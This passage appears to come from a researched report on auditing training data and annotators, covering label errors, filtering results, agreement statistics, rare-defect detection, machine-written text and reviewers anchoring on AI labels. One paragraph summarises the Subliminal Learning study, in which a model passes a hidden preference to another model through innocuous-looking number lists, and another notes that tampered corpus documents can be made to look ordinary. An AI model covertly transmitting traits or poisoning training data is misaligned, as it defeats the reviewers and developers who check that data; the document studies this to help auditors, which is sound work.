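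Larson and Leach tested whether software could find the wrong labels with less effort, using a common method called confident learning. A model learns from the existing labels and then estimates how likely each category is for pages it has not seen. The method flags a page if these estimates conflict strongly enough with its label. With 11 models, it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the test labels that the volunteers had judged wrong or doubtful, and the most accurate model found the fewest. The method did poorly because the models had learned from labels with the same mistakes. If a third of the training pages marked "letter" are something else, a good model will learn to call such pages letters.

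Human judgment is the standard in this comparison, so the reviewers' own mistakes count against the software. But the gap is too large for those mistakes to be the main explanation. The software could still help a team that can't read everything choose a risk-based sample. When the auditors ranked pages by how suspicious their labels looked and took the top 4,719, between 34.5% and 40.0% had wrong labels, about three times the rate among pages chosen at random.

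People also did better than software at finding personal data. Nine annotators searched the same 400,000 pages and found such data on 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. On pages that people had already checked, four commercial and open-source tools found between 70% and 97% of the documents with Social Security numbers. None of the tools had a detector for any of seven of the 11 kinds of personal data, such as place of birth and religion. They could find addresses but couldn't tell a home address from an employer's, which a person can usually do from the rest of the page.

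The team had also estimated the error rate from a sample in 2023, so its full review shows how well sampling works. The sample had 1,000 training pages from each category and gave an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages with more than one valid label. Reading all the training pages gave 9.0%, a small difference but more than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages and notice inconsistencies they would miss in a sample. For instance, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and were more common under the second. Readers noticed this only after seeing many pages from both categories.

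### Whether good text is useful text

All three audits looked for fairly obvious faults. A reviewer may also have to decide whether an acceptable page is good enough to keep. *DataComp-LM* (2024) gives some reason to doubt the usual assumption that careful, well-edited writing makes better training data. The project trained models the same way on differently filtered web text and compared their results on a set of language tests.

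Its most successful filters were small classifiers that learned to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages. The team then kept the tenth of the web pages that most resembled the good examples. It tried several sets of examples, which amount to different ideas of what good text is. With models of 7 billion parameters, the average scores were:

- 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia;
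- 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to;
- 37.5 for a mixture of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to the reference data for GPT-3;
- 41.0 for a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The filter based on forum posts and instructions scored highest by a wide margin, although few editors would prefer forum posts to an encyclopedia. RefinedWeb, a web collection that had no such filter, scored 36.9. Choosing pages that resemble Wikipedia was therefore apparently no better than skipping this step, but the project did not repeat its runs often enough to show that a one-point gap is more than noise. Filtering by PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a page, did not help either. In a test with smaller models, keeping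 the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1.

In a second experiment, *DataComp-LM* replaced a third of the web text with material from reputable sources, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, an older and weaker collection, and by 1.4 points when it came from RefinedWeb. It lowered the score by 1.2 points when the web text was the project's own best-filtered set. The same material helped or hurt depending on the text it replaced, and a reviewer cannot tell which from reading an article.

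The paper calls the behaviour of filters "unintuitive", but these results don't show that human judgment is worthless. The forum posts in the winning filter were there because many people had voted for them, so they reflect a human preference for clear explanations. In these comparisons, people chose whole sources and did not grade individual pages, so the results are evidence against trusting a source's reputation, and only indirectly against trusting a careful reader. The models were small by current standards, and the team acknowledges that its best data set was weaker for code and mathematics.

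Some evidence suggests that readers' verdicts on cruder faults do predict how well a model performs. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of correct sentences in their audit with the performance of a translation model whose training data included two of the collections. Across 21 languages, the rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The amount of data was a better predictor, at 0.66. The product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences, was the best, at 0.73. These figures are uncertain because they cover only 21 languages, and languages with more data also tended to have cleaner data. Even so, text in the wrong language very probably hurts a translation model. Readers seem to be much better at recognising useless text than at ranking acceptable text.

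### Faults that a reader is likely to miss

The smaller a sample is, the more likely it is to miss rare items. Annotators found 60 statements about someone's health in RVL-CDIP. Even if each was on a different page, a person reading 3,000 random pages would have had only a 36% chance of seeing at least one.

Plausible falsehoods are also hard to catch without checking facts. None of the three audits required readers to do that, and they could not have done it at two minutes a page. The closest thing to a factual check was the comparison of translated sentences. About two-thirds of the sampled WikiMatrix pairs did not match, often because two similar sentences described different facts. In one pair, the English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch one named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true at the time and well written,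 so a reader could catch the mismatch only by comparing their meanings. Someone reading an ordinary web page has no correct version beside a false statement to compare it with.

Auditors can miss machine-written text in the same way. Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate how much of it their corpora contained, which they consider an important gap. Burchell and colleagues removed only a limited amount, because it is hard to detect. Their readers could mark a text as unnatural, but a fluent machine translation or a competent chatbot answer looks natural. Someone who tampers with a corpus can also try to make the altered documents look ordinary, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

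People can easily recognise near-duplicates when they see them side by side, but finding them by reading is almost impossible. In the RVL-CDIP dataset, 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or close variant among the training pages, such as the same order form filled in for another purchase. A model can do well on those pages partly by remembering what it has seen. To find the pairs by reading, someone would have to remember 320,000 training pages while going through 40,000 test pages, a total of 12.8 billion possible pairs. Larson and Leach instead used software to pick out the ten most similar training pages for each test page and then compare their images and text more closely. People judged 1,528 of the candidate pairs to set the thresholds, and were unsure about only 56. The final method missed about one true pair in six, so the real share of test pages with duplicates is probably higher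 than 35.2%.

A reader may notice that content is missing if the case is extreme. In the HPLT collection, 99% of the documents in Dyula, a West African language, came from religious websites, as did more than 90% of those in Fon, Bemba and Tumbuka. Anyone who read 50 Dyula documents would surely see that nearly all were about religion, but a form with questions about language, pornography and naturalness has no place to record this. Burchell and colleagues, who warn that models trained on such data could be biased towards religious language, found the pattern by counting web addresses. None of these four languages was among the 22 that people inspected.

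RVL-CDIP is narrow in a less obvious way. Its pages come from one industry, date from about the 1950s to 2006, and are mostly scans of paper. Models that learned to sort them from images alone lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources. The volunteers who checked the labels could not see this loss even though they read every page, because their task was to compare each page with its label. As with the ten lost-pet stories, they had no reference sample to compare the corpus with.

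Some patterns are visible to every reader but look irrelevant. During the tobacco lawsuits, lawyers and archivists stamped identification codes on the documents, and 92% of the RVL-CDIP pages have one. A reader would have no reason to mark these codes as a fault. But each company numbered its files in its own way, so the codes hint at the kind of document. On handwritten pages, 98% of the codes consist of a group of five digits and a group of four, a format that is much less common in the other categories. A classifier that received only information about the codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. One of the best models had also learned from the codes, and it lost 11 points of accuracy when the auditors removed them.

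Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe a case in which even a suspicious reader would find nothing. They gave a model a preference, such as a favourite animal, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists acquired the same preference, even though the numbers had no apparent connection with animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had not started from the same base model, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any model could read. The problem therefore mainly concerns developers who train a model on the output of another model with the same base, a common practice with synthetic data. These developers would learn more from a record of which model wrote the data than from reading more of it.

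## Checking how accurate the reviewers are

The audits depended on their readers' verdicts, but the auditors rarely measured how often the readers were wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues came closest, by having a non-speaker repeat some of the ratings. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labelling data is a form of measurement and that teams should test it like any other. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and found that teams mostly judged quality by how often people agreed, even when the teams doubted that agreement made the labels right.

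### What agreement measures

The simplest measure is the share of documents on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can mislead when most documents are sound, because two reviewers who flag few documents will agree on nearly all of them. The table shows two invented reviews of 1,000 documents each.

| | Rare defect | Common defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 10 | 480 |
| Only the first flags | 20 | 20 |
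| Only the second flags | 20 | 20 |
| Neither flags | 950 | 480 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 94.2% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In the first review, each person flags 3% of the documents. If they did so at random, both would flag 0.09% of the documents and both would pass 94.09%, so they would agree about 94.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

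κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the rare defect, kappa is 0.018/0.058, or 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but can handle more than two reviewers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. In the two invented reviews, it is almost identical to kappa.

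Real projects show the same gap. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), the three authors, doctoral students trained in political science, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. When they looked for commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37. For fiscal policy, they agreed on 88%, and alpha was 0.73. Commercial issues were rare in the texts, so chance alone would have produced much of the agreement. With only 100 texts, changing a single label can also move alpha a lot when the category is rare.

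An agreement coefficient is hard to interpret without the counts used to calculate it. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found 22 published measures of agreement and note that nobody has settled which value is good enough.

### Why reviewers can agree and be wrong

Two reviewers may make the same mistake because they share a misunderstanding or follow the same faulty guideline. In the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If the guideline mentions only factual accuracy, every reviewer can pass the answer, and citizens who rely on it may apply too late.

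Efforts to raise agreement can make the labels less useful. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The coders could not agree on whether an interrupted exchange was one reference or three, so the team had them label longer passages. The team expected this to improve agreement, but it could no longer count how often a lawyer repeated a claim, and repetition may affect how a jury hears the claim.

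Agreement between reviewers doesn't help detect narrowing either. If two reviewers pass all ten of the lost-pet stories, their agreement is 100%. Kappa is undefined here, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

### Seeded items

To measure reviewers' accuracy, a team needs documents whose correct verdict it already knows. It can mix these documents into the ordinary work without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The share of the seeded defective documents that reviewers flag estimates their sensitivity, and the share of the seeded sound documents that they pass estimates their specificity.

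A reviewer who flags 70 of 100 seeded defects has an estimated sensitivity of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 78%. If the reviewer then finds no defects in 1,200 documents, the detection limit is 0.32% if the true sensitivity is 78%, and 0.42% if it is 60%.

The estimate applies only to the kinds of defect that the team seeded. Cutting a page off in mid-sentence is much easier than writing a convincing false statement, so a test may consist mostly of easy cases. Two of the interviewees warned that known answers that don't represent the concept will systematically fail to catch labelling problems. If the author of a faulty guideline also writes the answer key, reviewers who repeat the fault will get full marks. The team also has to remove every seeded defect before training.

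### Double review and adjudication

In double review, two people read the same document independently. How much this helps depends on how the team combines their verdicts. Suppose each reviewer has 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one flag is enough, they catch 91% of the defects but also flag about 4% of the sound documents. If the team requires two flags, they catch only 49% of the defects and wrongly flag 0.04% of the sound documents.

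In practice, two reviewers' mistakes are probably related, because some defects are hard for everyone to spot. If both reviewers always missed the same 20% of defects and each independently caught 87.5% of the rest, each would still have 70% sensitivity. Together they would catch only 79% of all defects, compared with 91% if their mistakes were unrelated.

Double review can also give a rough estimate of how many defects both reviewers missed. In the rare-defect review above, they flagged 50 documents between them. Suppose a third person confirms that all 50 are defective. The second reviewer found 10 of the 30 defects the first had found, which suggests a sensitivity of about one in three. The second reviewer's 30 would then be about a third of all the defects, so there would be about 90 in total, and both reviewers would have missed about 40. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same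 way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the same defects are hard for both reviewers to spot, the true number of misses is higher.

In adjudication, someone decides the final label when reviewers disagree. An adjudicator who sees only the 40 disputed documents will settle those cases but miss every defect that both reviewers passed. Larson and Leach's audit of tobacco-company documents partly avoided this problem because the project lead also checked some pages that the volunteers had approved.

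The adjudicator should also find out why people disagreed. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of labelling problems:

- a reviewer did not follow the guideline;
- the guideline does not cover the case;
- the document does not contain enough information to decide;
- the answer depends on personal values or beliefs;
- the wrong kind of person, or a model, did the labelling.

Retraining reviewers makes sense when they disagree because some of them made mistakes, but when they disagree because the guideline is inadequate, the guideline needs to be improved. Managers often get this wrong. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers.

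A useful test is to give reviewers the same document again some weeks later. If a reviewer gives a different verdict the second time, they are probably guessing or tired. If two reviewers disagree and each repeats their original verdict, they probably read the guideline differently or hold different views. Very few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a test. When they asked one interviewee about it, the person said, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

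### Why most flags are wrong when defects are rare

Suppose a team has 100,000 documents, of which 100 are defective, and its reviewers have 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity. They will flag 70 of the defective documents and miss 30. They will also flag 1,998 (2%) of the 99,900 sound documents. Only 70 of the 2,068 flagged documents, or 3.4%, are defective.

The first review is still useful because a second reader can check the flagged documents in about 69 hours, compared with over 3,300 hours for the whole set. But if the second reader has the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewers', 49 defective and 40 sound documents will remain flagged, and the second reader will have missed another 21 defects. The first reviewers would need a specificity of 99.93% for half of their flags to be right.

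False alarms also make it hard to estimate prevalence. The reviewers flag 2.07% of the documents, about 20 times the true share of defective ones. A team that knows their error rates exactly can correct for this:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.02068 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.1%.

But the correction is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity is 98.1% and the team assumes 98%, the estimated prevalence is below zero. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the team would need to seed about 75,000 sound documents. For a defect this rare, it is better to have someone check every flagged document and use seeded defects only to estimate how many the reviewers missed.

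### Whether people miss more when defects are rare

The calculations above assume that sensitivity stays the same at any prevalence. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items on a screen, suggest that sensitivity may fall when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a 2005 study by Wolfe and co-authors, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in baggage screening, mammogram reading and the detection of driving hazards.

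*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably with how common the targets were. But when targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, so they missed more of them and usually raised fewer false alarms. This shift was large, and its size did not differ reliably between professional searchers and novices. The average may be too high, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

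Attention may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They blame mind wandering for most misses of the rarer targets.

It is less clear how far these results apply to reading. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and none asked people to read a page and decide whether it was garbled or misleading. Reviewing documents does resemble medical screening in some ways. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert moves on, and that only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have cancer.

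Some evidence suggests that the effect can also reverse. People who sort items one at a time without feedback may widen a category as it becomes rarer, so a reviewer looking for abusive pages might start to flag merely rude ones. In some experiments, people applied the category too strictly when they received feedback after every item and too leniently when they received none. Reviewers who read documents usually get little feedback, so their work may be closer to the second case. A team can't assume that its reviewers will miss 30% of rare defects, or that a test in which half the documents are defective will show how they perform on an ordinary crawl.

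Seeded items may help reviewers miss fewer rare errors, as well as measure how many they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the team mixed in extra displays known to contain a T and gave feedback on these, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. Airport security already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

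In a second experiment, the students searched for both T and O, and seeding only one of the letters made them no better at finding the other. This suggests that seeding a corpus with garbled pages could help reviewers notice garbled pages but do little to help them notice false statements. The sensitivity a team measures with seeded items may also be higher than its reviewers' sensitivity without them.

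Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe's team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also led to more false alarms. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search reduced the effect in one study but not in another.

### Whether people recognise machine-written text

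Machine-written pages are a special case because they may be perfectly good. A team that wants to exclude them, or at least count them, needs reviewers who can recognise them.

An early study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), tested whether crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, could tell machine writing from human writing. Each of the 780 participants rated five short stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when they came from the newer GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the participants was close to zero, and they cited the same features, such as spelling mistakes, as evidence of both human and machine writing.

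The team then tried three kinds of brief training. The most effective one used three practice texts with the answers explained and raised accuracy to about 55%. The improvement was statistically significant overall, but not for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

Four years later, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reported a very different result. Readers judged 300 English articles of fewer than 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Five readers who often used such models for writing and editing took part in every round, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one article, even though the models had paraphrased some of the machine texts or rewritten them to sound human.

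The difference is mainly due to the readers. Russell and colleagues also tested four people who rarely or never used models for writing. These four felt confident, but they flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones, which is little better than the crowd workers did in 2021. On the same articles, the frequent users flagged 93% of the machine-written ones and at most about 4% of the human-written ones. The team hadn't trained them, but their own work had given them far more practice than three examples could. They knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused, while the inexperienced readers treated any unusual word as suspicious. The longer articles and the requirement to explain each verdict in writing may also have helped.

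The way the team found its experts makes the result less general. It first tested five people, one of whom edited model output daily and did almost perfectly, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is good evidence that the experience matters, but these five experts are too few to show how well frequent users do in general. Their accuracy also varied. One identified only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of those rewritten to sound human, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round.

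In a real corpus, the share of machine-written text may be far from the 50% in this test. If it is 1%, a reader who catches 93% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4% of human ones will flag 93 machine-written pages and 396 human ones out of 10,000. The majority vote of the five experts did better, with no false alarms on 150 human articles, but by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. The vote cost $10 per article, since each reader earned $2. Newer models have replaced the ones in the test, so a reader's list of suspicious words may already be out of date.

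A more recent experiment is inconclusive. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 judges to pick the human-written text from pairs of opinion pieces. All the writers had used a chatbot, and most had copied its text almost word for word. They differed only in whether they had been warned about detection software. Judges chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Because both texts contained machine writing, this figure does not measure how well the judges could detect it. Even the small preference is uncertain, because the statistical test treated 1,999 verdicts on only 41 texts as independent.

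### Whether models are the more consistent reviewers

When people disagree this much, a team might prefer to have models do the labelling, and Nakamura and colleagues make a fairly strong case for this. They gave 13 models the same texts and written instructions as the three doctoral students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the models had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, while the same 12 models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Only Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than the models did.

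The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts and instructions, not from mistakes specific to models. They tested this by rewriting the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too, although two small ones got worse. A team with low agreement should therefore try improving its instructions before replacing its reviewers.

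The comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they could be. Unlike a professional team, the students had no training or practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. Most of the instructions were also drafted with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, although the main results held for three studies that had their own detailed instructions. The tasks all had yes-or-no answers, and none involved garbled pages, false statements or other typical faults in a corpus.

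These results measure agreement, and thirteen models that learned from similar text may agree because they share a mistake, which the students may share too. Models don't get tired, but Harvey and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of the instructions can change their labels dramatically. Two of their interviewees found that models made fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain. If a task is meant to find out what people prefer, a model's labels are the wrong kind of data, however consistent they are.

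Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people first label a small random sample to test the instructions, that several models then label more texts, and that people review the texts on which the models disagree. This directs human effort to unclear cases, but it will not reveal mistakes that all the models make. To find those, people also need to judge a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, before seeing the models' labels.

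## Keeping AI suggestions out of human judgments

People tend to move towards the first answer they see, including a model's, especially if it is plausible. Psychologists call this anchoring. A reviewer who anchors on a model's label may read the document carefully and still add little independent evidence. The same can happen when a reviewer privately asks a chatbot for a verdict, and the team may then not know that a model was involved.

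### Approving a model's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly AI suggestions influence human judgments. They hired 410 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people annotated each excerpt, ticking whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "employers" or "getting back to normal".

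A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen, each in a different form:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags";
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- labels already highlighted in the answer form.

The team repeated the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with excerpts from conversations in Boston.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on average without them, and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels. An extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the difference. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better.

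The annotators did not seem to be neglecting the work. The team gave each person two test excerpts to check basic understanding. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not change significantly when people saw suggestions. But these tests were easy, because the team had picked excerpts on which at least 13 of 15 people had already agreed. Someone could pass them and still follow the model whenever an excerpt was ambiguous.

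The labels themselves changed a lot. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree before a label counted.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Highlighted labels produced the most unanimous approval. Even when people were told that the suggestions came from AI, a majority accepted at least 81% of GPT-4's labels. Because everyone saw the same suggestions, an agreement coefficient would also make the assisted labels look more reliable.

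The assisted labels could easily lead someone analysing the conversations to a different conclusion. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts. With the plain list of suggestions, they applied it to 19, which made it as common as "getting back to normal".

### How approval narrows a set of labels

Suppose 100 people write comments explaining why they got vaccinated, and annotators record one main reason for each. In 40 comments the reason is obvious, with ten each for family, work, fear of illness and news reports. The other 60 mention family and one of the other three reasons (20 comments each), and either label would be defensible. Annotators working alone choose family for half of these 60, while a model chooses family for all of them. When annotators review the model's labels, they accept 48 of the 60 ambiguous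 ones and change 12, four to each of the other reasons.

| Main reason | Labelled without suggestions | Model's draft | Draft after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 40 | 70 | 58 |
| Work | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Fear of illness | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| News reports | 20 | 10 | 14 |

Every label in the last column is defensible, but 58% of them are family, compared with 40% in the reference sample of unassisted labels. Each of the other reasons has almost a third fewer cases than in that sample.

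Approval also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Developers often score a model's labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct uses that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1. If the unassisted labels count as correct, the model was right in 40 of the 70 cases where it chose family, so its precision is 0.57. It found all 40 family cases, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.73. If the reviewed labels count as correct, its precision rises to 0.83 and its F1 to 0.91, although its draft is the same.

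Schroeder and colleagues found a larger effect. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels was 0.47 against the control group's labels, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4 gained most on a label about health education by community organisations, where its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its F1 stayed at 0.81 on a label about life after the pandemic. A developer who tested a model on labels it had helped to produce could report a big improvement even if the model was no better.

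The lower scores are also an inexact measure of accuracy, because the task was subjective, agreement among the annotators was low to moderate, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have corrected their mistakes. The two models matched each other better, with an average F1 of 0.62, than either matched the unassisted annotators. This suggests that the models used similar criteria for some labels and that people used different ones, but the experiment can't show which criteria were better. Experts might also be harder to influence than crowd workers, as might people looking for something as obvious as garbled text.

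### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including laws and official guidance, that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms. These algorithms help officials decide, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial or whether to investigate a family for child neglect.

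Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They often defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In studies, this automation bias has persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. People do overrule algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can lead people to trust wrong answers more.

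He concludes that requiring oversight can do harm. Officials who expect a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the blame falls on that person, who usually had little say in how the system worked. A data team could make the same mistake by using doubtful model-written labels because people had approved them. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, about half of the GPT-4 labels that won a majority probably would not have won one if nobody had seen the suggestions.

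Some evidence is more favourable to human oversight. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of its errors. In the labelling experiment's control group, which saw no suggestions, a majority of annotators did not choose 60% of GPT-4's labels, so people had their own views to contribute. Annotators' judgments became less independent when they saw the model's answer first, but a team can collect human judgments before showing that answer.

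Green would keep oversight of algorithms, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start. A data team can produce such evidence more easily than a court can, because it can plant known faults in documents and compare reviewers who see AI suggestions with reviewers who don't. A judge who detains a defendant never learns what would have happened if the defendant had been released. Green's argument is therefore strongest against teams that cite human approval without having measured what it catches.

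### Reviewers who use AI themselves

Hiding a model's suggestions doesn't help if reviewers open a chatbot in another window. An early estimate of how often this happens dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, and estimated that the workers had used a model for 33% to 46% of the 46 new ones. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%. Chatbots are also very good at this kind of task, so the estimate does not apply to crowd work in general.

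In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that came from a model. It also predates the paper's 2025 publication, since Stanford described the survey in November 2024 in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). According to that description, about 800 people took part, and fewer than 10% used models very frequently. The most common reason for using them was needing help to express thoughts, and many people also used AI when they found the instructions unclear.

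Participants' use of AI can differ greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, but had no independent proof that the flagged answers came from a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

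The suspected answers were more detailed but less varied. On a question about how drone operators should handle data, they covered a median of four themes, compared with one in the other answers. They were also more similar in meaning, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.35 on a scale where 1 means the same. Most suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so differences between the platforms may explain part of this. But *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on Prolific alone. Summaries that its classifier identified as machine-written kept more of the essential keywords (40% compared with 31%) but resembled one another more.

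*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share of projects affected could be higher or lower than 44%, because researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to respond, and others may not have looked for it. Of the 44, 57% had excluded suspect answers, and 14% had kept some without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

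All of these figures are for written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two outputs is better and then selects the chatbot's choice leaves no text to examine, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

### What is known about OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. The article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents, a company statement and interviews with anonymous workers.

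The documents show that contractors who check other contractors' work may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, so they have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They must not tell the person why they are suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reason is sensible for catching people, but it makes it harder for someone wrongly suspected to respond.

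Dismissals are less well documented. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said on the record that its contracts prohibit the use of language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Only the anonymous workers made claims about how common the practice is. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that many in a group of thousands had been caught. Another said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. Neither gave a count, and colleagues probably post only examples that already look suspicious. The report therefore shows that a ban exists and that companies have very likely enforced it, but it cannot show how many ratings came from models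 or whether any affected a finished product.

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and claimed to choose outputs at random or deliberately pick the worst ones. A ban on AI would not stop this, but seeded comparisons with an obvious best answer would probably reveal it.

### What a team can do

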